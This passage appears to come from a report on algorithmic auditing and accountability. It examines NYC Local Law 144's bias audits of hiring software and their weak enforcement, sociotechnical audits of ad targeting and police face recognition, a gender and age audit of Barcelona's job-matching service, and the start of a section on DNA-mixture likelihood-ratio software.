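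These studies describe the field before 2024, and later work on tools has changed that description only slightly. *Technical AI Governance in Practice* again finds that the tools neglect harms, communication and advocacy, but it appears to draw on the same 35 interviews, so it does not independently confirm the earlier finding. It adds that many evaluations work in only one language. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, address the problem of participation by designing audit tools with educators in Hawai'i. It is less clear whether any of these tools change how companies develop AI. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) found that most evaluations of such tools tested how easy they were to use and neglected their effect on development.

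### When publicity is enough

Ojewale and colleagues argue that measurement alone does not make a company answer for its product. Gender Shades supports them in some respects. Nobody with authority over Microsoft, IBM or Megvii made them explain why they had sold software that failed so often with darker-skinned women. The companies decided for themselves what to fix and how, and IBM chose a flattering way to count its remaining errors. The people whom the old versions had misclassified got nothing. In Bovens's terms, the press was a forum of sorts, but it could not require the companies to answer.

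Still, three companies improved their products within months without a lawsuit, a fine or a new law. Legislation would have taken years. Publicity also worked for some datasets. Microsoft discontinued an online collection of celebrity faces after the *Financial Times* investigated it. For Bovens, bad publicity can itself be a sanction, so these companies did face consequences.

Several things helped publicity work in the case of Gender Shades. The flaw was easy to express as a number and embarrassing for companies that sold themselves as leaders in AI. Their customers could compare them with named rivals. Above all, the fix was cheap by their standards and made the product better for everyone. A company has much less reason to respond when it would have to abandon a profitable product, or when its customers do not mind the flaw.

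Publicity also fades. We know IBM's product still had a 17% error rate for darker-skinned women in 2018 because Raji and Buolamwini chose to retest it. Nobody was required to, and the next version could have been worse. A law can at least require retesting, and New York City's Local Law 144 requires it every year for hiring software.

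## New York City's Local Law 144: compulsory bias audits of hiring software

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in late 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. Employers may not use certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

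The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote the detailed rule. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) records a first draft in September 2022, a second that December and a public hearing on each. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that the original proposal was meant to cover most automated hiring tools, but the final version applies only to those that substantially assist or replace human decisions.

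### Which tools and employers the law covers

An "automated employment decision tool" uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to make predictions about candidates or sort them into classes. It must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The department's rule limits this to three situations:

- The employer relies on the software's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
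- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on something else, such as a recruiter's judgment.

The law covers jobs based at an office in the city, at least part of the time, and remote jobs attached to one. Employment agencies in the city also have to comply. Screening counts as an employment decision, so an employer can't avoid the law by leaving the final choice to a human. But *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, exempts software that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite, because those people have not yet applied for a job.

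If the logistics company from the NIST example hired in New York, its CV-ranking tool would probably fall under the law, since recruiters read only the applications near the top of the list. If the company then told recruiters to read every application and give the ranking no more weight than experience, the same software would be exempt. Recruiters with 500 applications to read might still follow the ranking, but a job applicant could not find that out, and the law provides no formal way to challenge the company's view that its tool is exempt.

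The law places no duties on software vendors. Wright and colleagues explain that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. The duty to audit therefore falls on employers, who usually know least about how the software works.

### The audit and the points it leaves open

| Step | What the employer must do | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
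| Coverage | Get an audit of any tool that "substantially assists" its decisions | The employer judges whether its tool does so |
| Auditor | Use someone independent of the employer and the vendor | The city does not approve auditors, and the employer or vendor picks one |
| Data | Supply records of the tool's real use, or test data if records are too scarce | How many records are enough, which period they cover, what test data should look like |
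| Result | Report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both together | Any minimum ratio |
| Publication | Post a summary on its website or link to one | Any central register |
| Notice | Tell candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool | Whether to do so individually or through a general notice online |

For software that accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio from its selection rate. The group categories come from the workforce reports that large employers file with the federal government. A full audit contains 23 ratios, covering two sexes, seven categories of race or ethnicity, and the 14 combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, such as 15 Native American women among 1,000 applicants.

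Many tools give candidates a score instead. The auditor then calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for everyone. This can be misleading if the employer uses a higher cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median:

Audit ratio for women = 0.48 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 0.92

The employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 15 men and five women:

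Interview ratio for women = 0.05 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 0.33

The employer would correctly publish 0.92, even though men were three times as likely to get an interview.

The audit also leaves out age and disability. The logistics company's tool had a ratio of 0.85 for all women and 0.50 for women over 50, but its New York audit would include only the first figure. The auditor also does not have to examine what recruiters do with the output, even though the recruiter's role helps determine whether the law requires an audit.

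Auditors can't work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop or distribute the tool. But an audit firm that hopes for repeat business still has a reason to be lenient.

### What does one audit cover?

It is unclear whether an audit covers a vendor's product, one employer's use of it, or its use for a particular kind of job. The department lets a vendor commission an audit that pools data from several customers, even if they are not hiring for similar positions. An employer can rely on the result if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time.

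Pooling can hide a serious problem. Suppose a small employer and a large one both use the same tool:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Large employer | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 470 of 1,000 | 490 of 1,000 | 0.96 |

Both could publish 0.96. Allowing pooling is reasonable because a company that hires ten people a year can't produce a reliable ratio for 14 combined groups. But the small employer in the example has enough applicants to show a large disparity, and the rule doesn't require it to report its own figures alongside the pooled ones.

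### A bad result and a missing audit

According to the department's guidance, the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results" of an audit, so an employer with an impact ratio of 0.75 can publish it and keep using the software. Other laws against discrimination still apply. The department checks that audits and notices exist, but it refers complaints of discrimination to the Commission on Human Rights, which enforces the city's own anti-discrimination law.

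An employer who skips the audit or the notice faces a civil penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single violation. Wright and colleagues point out that the law does not specify whether a violation means one system, one applicant or one job posting, so an employer with ten vacancies might owe ten times as much on one reading as on another.

They also describe the drafters' hope that job seekers would compare the published results and avoid employers with biased tools, which would give employers and vendors a reason to improve. For this to work, candidates need to find the results and have somewhere else to apply. They also need an alternative to the software, which the law does little to provide. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) mentions a right to "opt out", but the city's guidance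 requires only instructions for requesting a reasonable accommodation under other laws, for example because of a disability. Anyone else who objects to the software may have to look for another job.

### Null compliance: 391 employers and 18 audits

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to act as job seekers and look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). An earlier search by Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, had found results from only five companies.

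It would be natural to conclude that 95% of employers were breaking the law, but the study can't show this. An employer without a published audit may:

- use no such software
- never have heard of the law
- have decided that its tool is exempt
- still be looking for an auditor
- have done an audit and kept it secret to avoid legal trouble
- have put the report somewhere the students did not find it

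An employer may also have sent its notice by email or post instead of publishing it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where the public cannot tell whether an employer has complied. Outsiders therefore cannot count the employers that fail to comply, only those that visibly do.

The compliance rate is very uncertain. If half of the 391 employers used a tool covered by the law, the 18 published reports would mean a rate of about 9%. If only 20 employers did, the rate would be 90%. Surveys suggest that hiring software is common, which makes the second case hard to believe, but no reliable figure exists for software that meets the city's definition. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers had stopped using such tools because of the law, and it would be lawful for them to publish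 no report.

The same problem affects the published results. The reports contained 386 impact ratios, and 96% of them were above 0.80. The software may be mostly fair, but employers with bad ratios also have a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. A published ratio of 0.60 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and no federal agency has promised to protect employers who publish. Wright and colleagues note that the damages could be much larger than the city's fines. Some employers may therefore prefer not to test their software at all.

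### What the 116 audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Six researchers, two of them at the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. A job seeker with only an evening to search would have found little. Some employers or auditors had replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy.

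The team found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of these companies use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. The comparison is suggestive but rough, because some tracking software only stores applications and not every large company hires in New York.

Missing demographic data was a major weakness. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and many employers do not ask. The auditor must report how many people fall into an unknown category but can leave them out of the ratios. Here is an invented case with 1,000 applicants, of whom 400 did not state their sex:

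| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who stated their sex | 126 of 300 | 150 of 300 | 0.84 |
| Applicants who did not | 60 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.60 |
| Everyone | 186 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 0.74 |

The employer would publish 0.84, which is above the four-fifths benchmark, while the true figure is below it. Missing data could also make a tool look worse than it is. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the audited tools could fall below the benchmark once they accounted for applicants whose group was unknown. This does not prove that the tools discriminated, but it does mean that many of the published ratios above the benchmark are weak evidence that the tools meet it.

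Auditors could estimate missing data on race and sex, for example by guessing sex from first names, but the city forbids it. The ban protects applicants from having software assign them a race or sex, sometimes wrongly. It also leaves auditors with few options when most applicants skip those questions.

One option is test data, which does not come from the employer's or another customer's real use of the tool. The department requires only an explanation of where the data came from and why the auditor used it. Tidy, invented CVs might produce an excellent ratio but reveal very little about how the tool treats people with employment gaps or foreign qualifications. An employer that has never asked applicants about race or sex can therefore satisfy the law without learning how its own applicants fared.

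Gerchick and colleagues also criticise audits that combine data without explaining how, and metrics that do not match how employers use the tools. They conclude that the audits are inadequate evaluations of bias. This is a fair judgment of the published documents, but the law requires only a public summary, so a careful auditor may have given the client a longer analysis in private.

Groves and others interviewed audit providers, who said they had difficulty getting the data they needed. Gerchick and colleagues report that the providers also feared bad actors could use the law's vagueness to pick favourable data or comply in form only. According to Wright and colleagues, employers and their auditors usually lack direct access to the vendor's model or training data. An auditor can therefore calculate that a group's ratio is 0.70 but not find out why.

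Groves and others also studied the public comments on the draft rule. They found that industry lobbying influenced the definition of a covered tool and helped keep age, disability and pregnancy out of the audits. The law's gaps therefore result partly from political compromise, and better statistics alone would not close them.

### State auditors check the city

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. He judged the enforcement "ineffective".

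The department relied mainly on complaints and received hardly any. The state auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general helpline, to complain about hiring software. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

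The law depends on reports from applicants, but an applicant who receives no notice may never learn that software rejected her. Even a perfect helpline might therefore not have produced many complaints.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. These violations were not proven, and some companies may have had more than one, but a few borderline judgments would not explain so large a difference. The department had a workbook for such reviews but did not use it, and it did not ask the city's technology office for help, though it could have.

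The 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had published something. The state auditors' figures therefore don't cover employers that published nothing, whose rate of violations may well be higher.

Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. But according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's office concluded that the department could have investigated on its own initiative and rarely did. If so, some of the blame for the lack of enforcement belongs to the department rather than the law.

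The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do more. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer complaint instructions, staff training, better reviews of published audits and checks that employers renew them every year. It refused to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the state auditors had found. Because it won't find out why it receives almost no complaints, the department has little basis for saying that most employers comply.

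The Comptroller could recommend changes but, like the audit offices Bovens describes, had to rely on others to press for them. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells bias audits, and DLA Piper advises employers, so both firms have a commercial reason to predict stricter enforcement.

### A new commissioner in 2026

Stricter enforcement now looks more likely. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, took over the department in early 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since given it more money and staff, and it has a new division for research and data analysis. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to its clients, the law firm WilmerHale counts algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and tells companies to list their automated hiring tools. In a speech reported in The Chief's *As AI threatens workers,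 NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws.

The rule for hiring tools appears to be the same as in 2023. The final rules the department issued on June 23, 2026 concerned sick leave, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Employers still decide whether their software falls under Local Law 144, and the law still doesn't require them to act on a poor ratio.

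With more analysts, the department could at least catch the kind of faults the state auditors found in published reports. Finding employers that should have published a report but didn't would take more effort. Investigators could ask large employers how they use their software, or start from vendors' customer lists. The department declined to do that sort of work before Levine arrived, and he may see it differently. He also has to deal with hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, which affect far more New Yorkers and are easier to prove.

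### Does the law reward silence?

Defenders of Local Law 144 can point out that it lets anyone read how dozens of commercial hiring tools treated different groups, whereas the public previously had no such figures. Gerchick and colleagues have turned the reports into an open dataset that others can analyse. Auditors now have paying clients and some experience, which other cities and states could draw on. The embarrassing comparison between one problem and 17 was possible only because 32 companies had put their audits online. A stricter law might also have failed to pass, given how hard the industry lobbied over the definition.

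The critics have the better argument about incentives, however. An employer that publishes an audit pays for the work, exposes itself to lawsuits and invites researchers and state auditors to look for mistakes. A rival that calls its software a minor aid to recruiters avoids all of this, and so far has run little risk of a fine. The published audits are therefore likely to overrepresent employers with good results or cautious lawyers. They can be useful for studying how companies carry out audits, but they are a poor guide to how fair hiring software is in New York and don't show whether the law has reduced discrimination.

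Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central collection of audits, standard formats and a requirement to preserve old reports. These changes would save researchers hundreds of hours, but the collection would still contain only what employers chose to submit. To deal with null compliance, the city could require every large employer to declare whether it uses software to screen candidates and how much weight it gives the output. Anyone could then spot a violation by noticing that a declaration was missing, and investigators who suspected a false declaration would have a specific statement to check. Employers that use no such software would have a little more paperwork.

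A minimum ratio could backfire if it were the only reform. It would force employers to act on a bad result, but if a ratio of 0.75 meant giving up the software, employers with bad results would have even more reason to claim that the law did not apply to them.

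## Targeted advertising and Barcelona's job service: audits of people and software together

A New York bias audit measures what hiring software does but not what recruiters do with it. Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Audits*, proposed the sociotechnical audit to examine both. The auditor tests the algorithm and also experiments on its users, giving them different outputs and measuring how they react.

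They tried the method on online advertising. The industry collects a great deal of personal data on the assumption that people respond better to advertisements chosen for them, and outsiders have had little chance to check that assumption.

### Swapping people's advertisements

The team built a browser extension, Intervenr, that could record the advertisements on web pages and replace them with others. They recruited and paid American adults who used Chrome on a computer. Of the 402 people who set up the extension, 244 completed the two weeks.

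In the first week, the extension only recorded. In the second, it swapped advertisements between randomly chosen pairs of participants, so each person saw real advertisements, in realistic combinations, that advertisers had aimed at the other participant in the pair.

After each week, participants rated a sample of the advertisements they had seen on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral. The team also tested whether participants recognised individual advertisements, and counted views and clicks. Clicks were too rare to be much use, since the 244 participants clicked on only 123 of about 315,000 advertisements.

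| Average rating | Own advertisements (week 1) | Partner's advertisements (week 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | 3.89 | 2.74 |
| Feeling of being represented | 4.10 | 2.77 |

Targeting worked better than showing people a stranger's advertisements, although participants were roughly neutral even about their own. A later and larger experiment is consistent with this. In *Social media advertising loads as prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 Facebook users install an extension that hid nearly all advertisements or replaced the microtargeted ones. They argue that microtargeting improves the match between users and advertisements.

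Lam and colleagues also found that after a week of the swap, participants' interest in their partner's advertisements had risen by about 17%, while interest in their own had hardly changed. The team suggests that some of the apparent benefit of targeting comes from familiarity, and doubts that the industry needs to collect so much data.

The evidence for this is weaker. When the team analysed all the ratings of individual advertisements together, the week of the study had a significant effect only on recognition. The study also had no control group that kept its usual advertisements for both weeks. However, the analysis combined people's own advertisements with their partner's, so it could have missed a change in one of the two. Participants also probably kept seeing their usual advertisements on their phones, which would have weakened the effect of the swap.

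In the experiment, removing targeting also appeared to reduce interest in advertisements more among participants who were not white or not men. An audit of the algorithm alone could not have shown this. Banning targeting to protect privacy might therefore make advertising less relevant to these groups in particular.

The auditors needed only the users' consent and a browser that allowed the extension, so they could run the audit without the advertising companies' cooperation. However, the companies did not have to answer for the results. Browser support was also not guaranteed, because Google, which makes Chrome and sells advertising, had announced changes that would limit what such extensions can do.

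### Scoring the police

Experiments on users are not always acceptable. Lam and colleagues give the example of risk scores in criminal courts, where an auditor could hardly ask judges to sentence real defendants with several different algorithms. *A Sociotechnical Audit* (Radiya-Dixit, 2022) instead draws mainly on published documents to examine police use of face recognition. Published a year before the advertising study, it uses the term "sociotechnical audit" for a scorecard of 41 yes-or-no questions about the law, the reliability of the software, officers' decisions and outside oversight.

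She scored three trials in England and Wales. South Wales Police got 3 out of 41 for its live cameras and 7 for a later phone app, and London's Metropolitan Police got 1 for its live cameras. In a conference paper of the same title, Radiya-Dixit and Neff (2023) reported that all three failed to meet the standards.

The audit also exposes a misleading statistic. Suppose cameras scan 10,000 people and produce ten matches, of which seven are wrong:

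False positive rate = 7 ÷ 10,000 = 0.07%

Precision = 3 ÷ 10 = 30%

Police forces often cite the first figure, which looks excellent mainly because most people in a crowd are not on any watchlist. Precision was 24% in the South Wales live trial and 19% in London. Officers reviewed the matches before approaching anyone, but in London only 36% of the matches they accepted and then checked were correct.

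The scores are cruder. A force scores zero on any question whose answer is not public, so a secretive force and a careless one can get the same score. Every question counts equally, although clear limits on who can go on a watchlist surely matter more than publishing detailed minutes of an ethics committee. Radiya-Dixit acknowledges that the questions need weights, and warns that a high score would not justify using the technology.

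She also points out that making police conduct visible does not make the police accountable for it. The Court of Appeal had already ruled the South Wales live trial unlawful, but face recognition spread. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) credits it with 962 arrests by the Metropolitan Police in a year. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras in a six-month pilot in Croydon, which led to 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The article also says the force planned to extend the cameras to the West End. Neither arrest total measures how often the software was wrong.

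In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog. Campaigners and courts had been pressing for rules throughout the four years since the scorecard, so the audit deserves only a small part of the credit.

### Seven stages at Barcelona's job service

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches registered job seekers with employers. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, and send employers a shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited about 497,000 entries in the agency's records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs a candidate with a vacancy, so a person considered for ten jobs appears ten times.

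| Stage | What happens | What the agency does not know or record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | An employer describes the job, pay and requirements | Whether the requirements exclude people unfairly, since it has no procedure for checking |
| 2. Assignment | One analyst takes charge of the vacancy | How analysts' decisions compare |
| 3. Keywords | The analyst turns the requirements into search terms | Which terms the analyst chose |
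| 4. Search | TalentClue looks for matching profiles | How the matching works, and which filters the analyst used |
| 5. Results | TalentClue returns a list of profiles | Who was eligible but missing from the list |
| 6. Shortlist | The analyst picks candidates from the list | Why the analyst chose or rejected someone |
| 7. Employer | The employer interviews candidates and hires | What happened to most of the shortlisted candidates |

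An auditor who looked only at the start and end of this process would have found little wrong. Women made up 51.5% of the registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. If only men and women count, men made up the other 48.5% and 50.2%. Dividing each group's share of the hires by its share of the candidates gives the impact ratio, because the total numbers cancel out:

Impact ratio for women = (49.8 ÷ 51.5) ÷ (50.2 ÷ 48.5) ≈ 0.967 ÷ 1.035 ≈ 0.93

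This is well above the four-fifths benchmark, which Galdón-Clavell borrows from the United States because European and Spanish law set no number. She also found no statistically significant difference between the sexes. But the shortlists look different when broken down by type of job.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
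| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men for badly paid and part-time jobs, and worse for the others. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 13.3% of the men and 10.4% of the women, which is also below the benchmark.

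The analyst's choice appears to have reinforced the usual gender divisions in a few sectors. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted, an impact ratio of about 0.46 by the same calculation as before. In healthcare, women's share rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, which gives men a ratio of about 0.78. Fifteen of the 20 sectors showed no significant change.

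Women's profiles also went to lower-paid vacancies, with an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men. A gap remained within 15 of the 20 sectors. But each sector includes different kinds of jobs, such as receptionists and programmers at a technology company, so this comparison does not show that women were matched to worse-paid versions of the same job.

The records contain nobody aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Galdón-Clavell considers three explanations: older people may not have registered, searches or employers may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data. Their complete absence from nearly half a million entries looks more like a fault in the data, since even severe discrimination would usually leave a few older people in the records. But TalentClue lets analysts filter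 candidates by age, and without a record of the filters, nobody can rule out that analysts excluded older people this way.

### Would an audit of the tool have passed it?

Galdón-Clavell argues that a "model-only" audit would have measured the change from registration to hiring, found nothing significant and declared the system fair. But the ratio of 0.93 reflects the choices of analysts and employers as well as the software's output, so it is a strange measure for an audit of the tool alone. An auditor would try to measure the tool's effect more directly, in the search results or the shortlist.

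The paper gives no overall shortlisting ratio for women, but its yearly figures allow an estimate. In 2017, analysts shortlisted about 18% of candidates and the gap between men and women was 6.5 percentage points. By 2022, the rate had fallen to about 9% and the gap to 1.3 points. If there were equal numbers of men and women, and the overall rate lay midway between theirs:

Impact ratio in 2017 = 14.75% ÷ 21.25% ≈ 0.69

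Impact ratio in 2022 = 8.35% ÷ 9.65% ≈ 0.87

A simple audit of the shortlists, with no breakdown by salary or hours, would therefore have flagged a problem in 2017. The same audit in 2022 would have found a ratio above the benchmark.

The 0.93 may also rest on the weakest data in the study, because employers did not systematically tell the agency whom they hired. The difference of 1.7 points was not statistically significant, which suggests that the records contain no more than about 3,300 hires. If employers were more likely to report some hires than others, the 0.93 could be too high or too low.

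The shortlist would not isolate the software's effect either, because an analyst drew it up. To isolate that effect, an auditor would need to compare the profiles that TalentClue returned with the eligible ones it left out, but the agency kept no record of the profiles left out. New York's Local Law 144, which Galdón-Clavell cites as an example, might not have required an audit here, because it exempts searches of CV databases.

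Her argument is much stronger as a warning about averages. Even in 2022, a single ratio for all jobs could have hidden a problem with full-time posts, and comparing men with women would not have revealed that people over 55 were missing. An auditor has to decide where in the process to measure, and which jobs and groups of people to measure separately. Going through all seven stages makes those choices easier to see.

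### What the records cannot settle

The records contain nothing about candidates' qualifications, skills or experience. The full-time ratio of 0.758 therefore has at least three possible explanations: TalentClue may have made women harder to find, analysts may have preferred men, or fewer women may have had the experience that employers wanted. A different party would be responsible in each case. Galdón-Clavell accepts that she cannot separate these effects and does not claim that the gaps prove their cause.

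She is less cautious in places, such as when she rules out candidates' preferences as an explanation for the full-time gap because analysts do the matching. But an analyst might reasonably pass over someone whose profile asks for shorter hours, and she acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that applicants' characteristics may have contributed.

Gender is missing from 24% of the records and country of origin from 14.5%. It is unclear which records the 24% refers to, because the paper also counts more than 240,000 men and more than 240,000 women, which together would be nearly all of the 497,000 entries. In the tables, analysts shortlisted 11.89% of men overall, a higher rate than in any of the three salary bands, so the bands must leave out many entries or use a different base.

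Some groups are also very small. Only 285 records belong to people who gave their gender as non-binary or other. Analysts shortlisted about ten of these, compared with the 34 they would have shortlisted at the men's rate. Galdón-Clavell calls this result only indicative. The results for men and women rest on far more records, but the same candidate can appear many times, so standard significance tests overstate how certain those results are.

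Galdón-Clavell works at Eticas, an AI auditing firm, and used its method. A European Union research project funded the work and limited it to bias and fairness, so it does not assess privacy or governance. Barcelona Activa gave access to five years of records, which uninvited auditors rarely get. Eticas stands to gain if regulators decide that narrow audits are inadequate, which is a reason to check the paper's broader claims carefully. However, the paper reflects poorly on the agency, and the author reports many of the weaknesses herself.

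The paper was finished about four years after its most recent data. It recommends that the agency record search terms, train analysts and monitor its results, but does not report whether the agency has done so or whether anyone offered to reconsider the affected candidates.

### What the vendor did not disclose

Barcelona Activa was responsible for a service whose central component it could not inspect. TalentClue did not give the agency or the auditors:

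- the method it uses to match a search with a profile, which might look for identical words, similar spellings or similar meanings
- the weight that each piece of information carries in the ranking
- the results of any fairness tests of its own

The matching method could matter a lot in Spanish, where many job titles have a masculine and a feminine form. An analyst who types "ingeniero" might miss a woman who describes herself as an "ingeniera" if the platform matches exact words, but would probably find her if it compares meanings. The agency can't correct for this without knowing which method it has bought.

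The agency was also part of the problem. It could have recorded its analysts' search terms, filters and reasons without help from the vendor, TalentClue. A simple log of age filters might have explained the missing over-55s. If its contract allowed, the agency could perhaps also have tested the platform from outside by entering pairs of invented profiles that differed only in sex and seeing which came up.

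TalentClue may not know what analysts and employers did with its results. This matters for the EU's AI Act, which treats recruitment software as high-risk and requires its providers to monitor it after sale. Galdón-Clavell points out that customers hold much of the necessary data, such as who reached a shortlist. The vendor knows how the matching works and the agency knows more about the outcomes, so neither can explain a disparity alone. Following an agreement in May 2026 to amend the act, its requirements for high-risk systems will apply only from December 2, 2027.

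She recommends that public agencies insist on documentation, test results and access to data before they buy, when they probably have the most bargaining power. Vendors know that an agency that has used a platform for five years would find it expensive to leave.

### Yearly audits or continuous monitoring?

Galdón-Clavell bases the case for continuous monitoring mainly on the shrinking gender gap. Auditors who examined the system only in 2017 would have reached the opposite conclusion from those who examined it only in 2022, although the paper reports no record of anyone retraining the model or deliberately intervening. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of advertising to minors on TikTok, also mentions quickly outdated results as a weakness of current algorithm audits.

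Part of the improvement in Barcelona came from the halving of the shortlisting rate, which would have cut the gap to about 3.3 points even if women's chances relative to men's had stayed the same. The gap actually fell to 1.3 points, but the paper's evidence does not show whether the process became fairer or the mix of candidates and vacancies changed.

Galdón-Clavell wants deployers to track fairness while a system is in use, with set thresholds for escalating problems, and independent auditors to continue periodic checks. If a vendor's update to its ranking caused a sudden change, monitoring could catch it months before the next audit. It would also leave a record for the auditor to examine.

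Her data support repeated measurement more than continuous measurement. They show a change over five years in yearly steps, which an annual audit of the shortlists would have caught. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If an agency tests for a gender gap every week at the common 5% significance threshold, it should expect two or three false alarms a year (52 × 0.05 = 2.6) even when there is no real difference. With separate tests for ten sectors, it would get about 26, and the staff investigating them would soon stop taking them seriously.

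Continuous monitoring by the deployer is also internal audit, and the deployer may prefer not to look too closely. The paper suggests that outside evaluation firms could support this monitoring. That would make it more independent if the firms could publish their findings, but it would also create steady work for companies like Eticas.

### What audits of integrated systems leave out

The Barcelona audit is unusual in following candidates through a whole organisation. For their August 2026 review of audits that look beyond the model, Davis and colleagues kept only 58 of the 4,259 documents they started with. Those 58 include Lam's advertising experiment; twenty concern healthcare and seven concern hiring.

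Some of these audits examine the links within a single product, such as whether errors arise when a hospital's records pass to a diagnostic model. Others examine how people use the product, such as how doctors use its advice when deciding which patients to see first. A few examine several AI systems in a chain, where one model might summarise a patient's records and another predict the patient's risk from the summary.

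Even these audits most often measured technical performance, which was assessed in 69% of the documents. Only six of the 58 assessed whether connected parts were compatible, and only four assessed oversight, meaning who has the authority to question or overrule a result. In Barcelona, assessing oversight would include asking who could challenge an analyst's shortlist. About two thirds of the documents divided the auditing among several roles, often without making clear who was responsible for the conclusion.

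Vendors were largely missing too. Only about a quarter of the documents discussed involving them, and developers of general-purpose models rarely worked with the companies that built products on them to trace problems between model and product. Davis and colleagues describe one risk of depending on a vendor. Belo, a financial start-up in Argentina, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts, and it could appeal only through an online form. Testing the model's answers would not have revealed that risk.

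The review searched mainly academic databases in November 2024, so it misses later work and many audits that companies keep private, some of which may involve vendors more closely. Davis and colleagues argue that trade secrets are not a sufficient reason for vendors to refuse access. Makers of medical devices also have trade secrets, yet an international audit programme gives regulators full access to the systems it covers.

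## DNA-mixture software: audits that met the standard and still fell short

Few of the audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed cited an established standard. American crime laboratories have had a standard since 2020 for the software they use to analyze mixed DNA samples, and they cite their compliance with it to persuade judges that the results are reliable. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) examined five audits of this software and concluded that all five could pass as compliant while falling short of what the standard was meant to achieve.

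### What a likelihood ratio means

A swab from a gun or a door handle often contains DNA from several people. At each place on the genome that analysts examine, a person has two variants, called alleles, one from each parent. Three people can therefore leave up to six alleles, and the analyst doesn't know which ones came from the same person. Some alleles may not show up because the sample is so small, and the equipment can produce false ones.

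Probabilistic genotyping software tries a great many combinations of profiles and weighs how well each explains the sample. With STRmix, one of the two leading programs, the analyst first has to enter the number of people who contributed. The program then compares two explanations:

Likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA result if the suspect contributed ÷ probability if an unknown person did instead

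If these probabilities are 0.02 and 0.00002, the ratio is 1,000. It is easy to mistake this for odds of 1,000 to 1 that the suspect left the DNA, but the odds also depend on who else could have left it. Suppose that one of 10,000 people must have done so and nothing else points to any of them:

Odds for the suspect = (1 ÷ 9,999) × 1,000 ≈ 0.10, or a probability of about 9%

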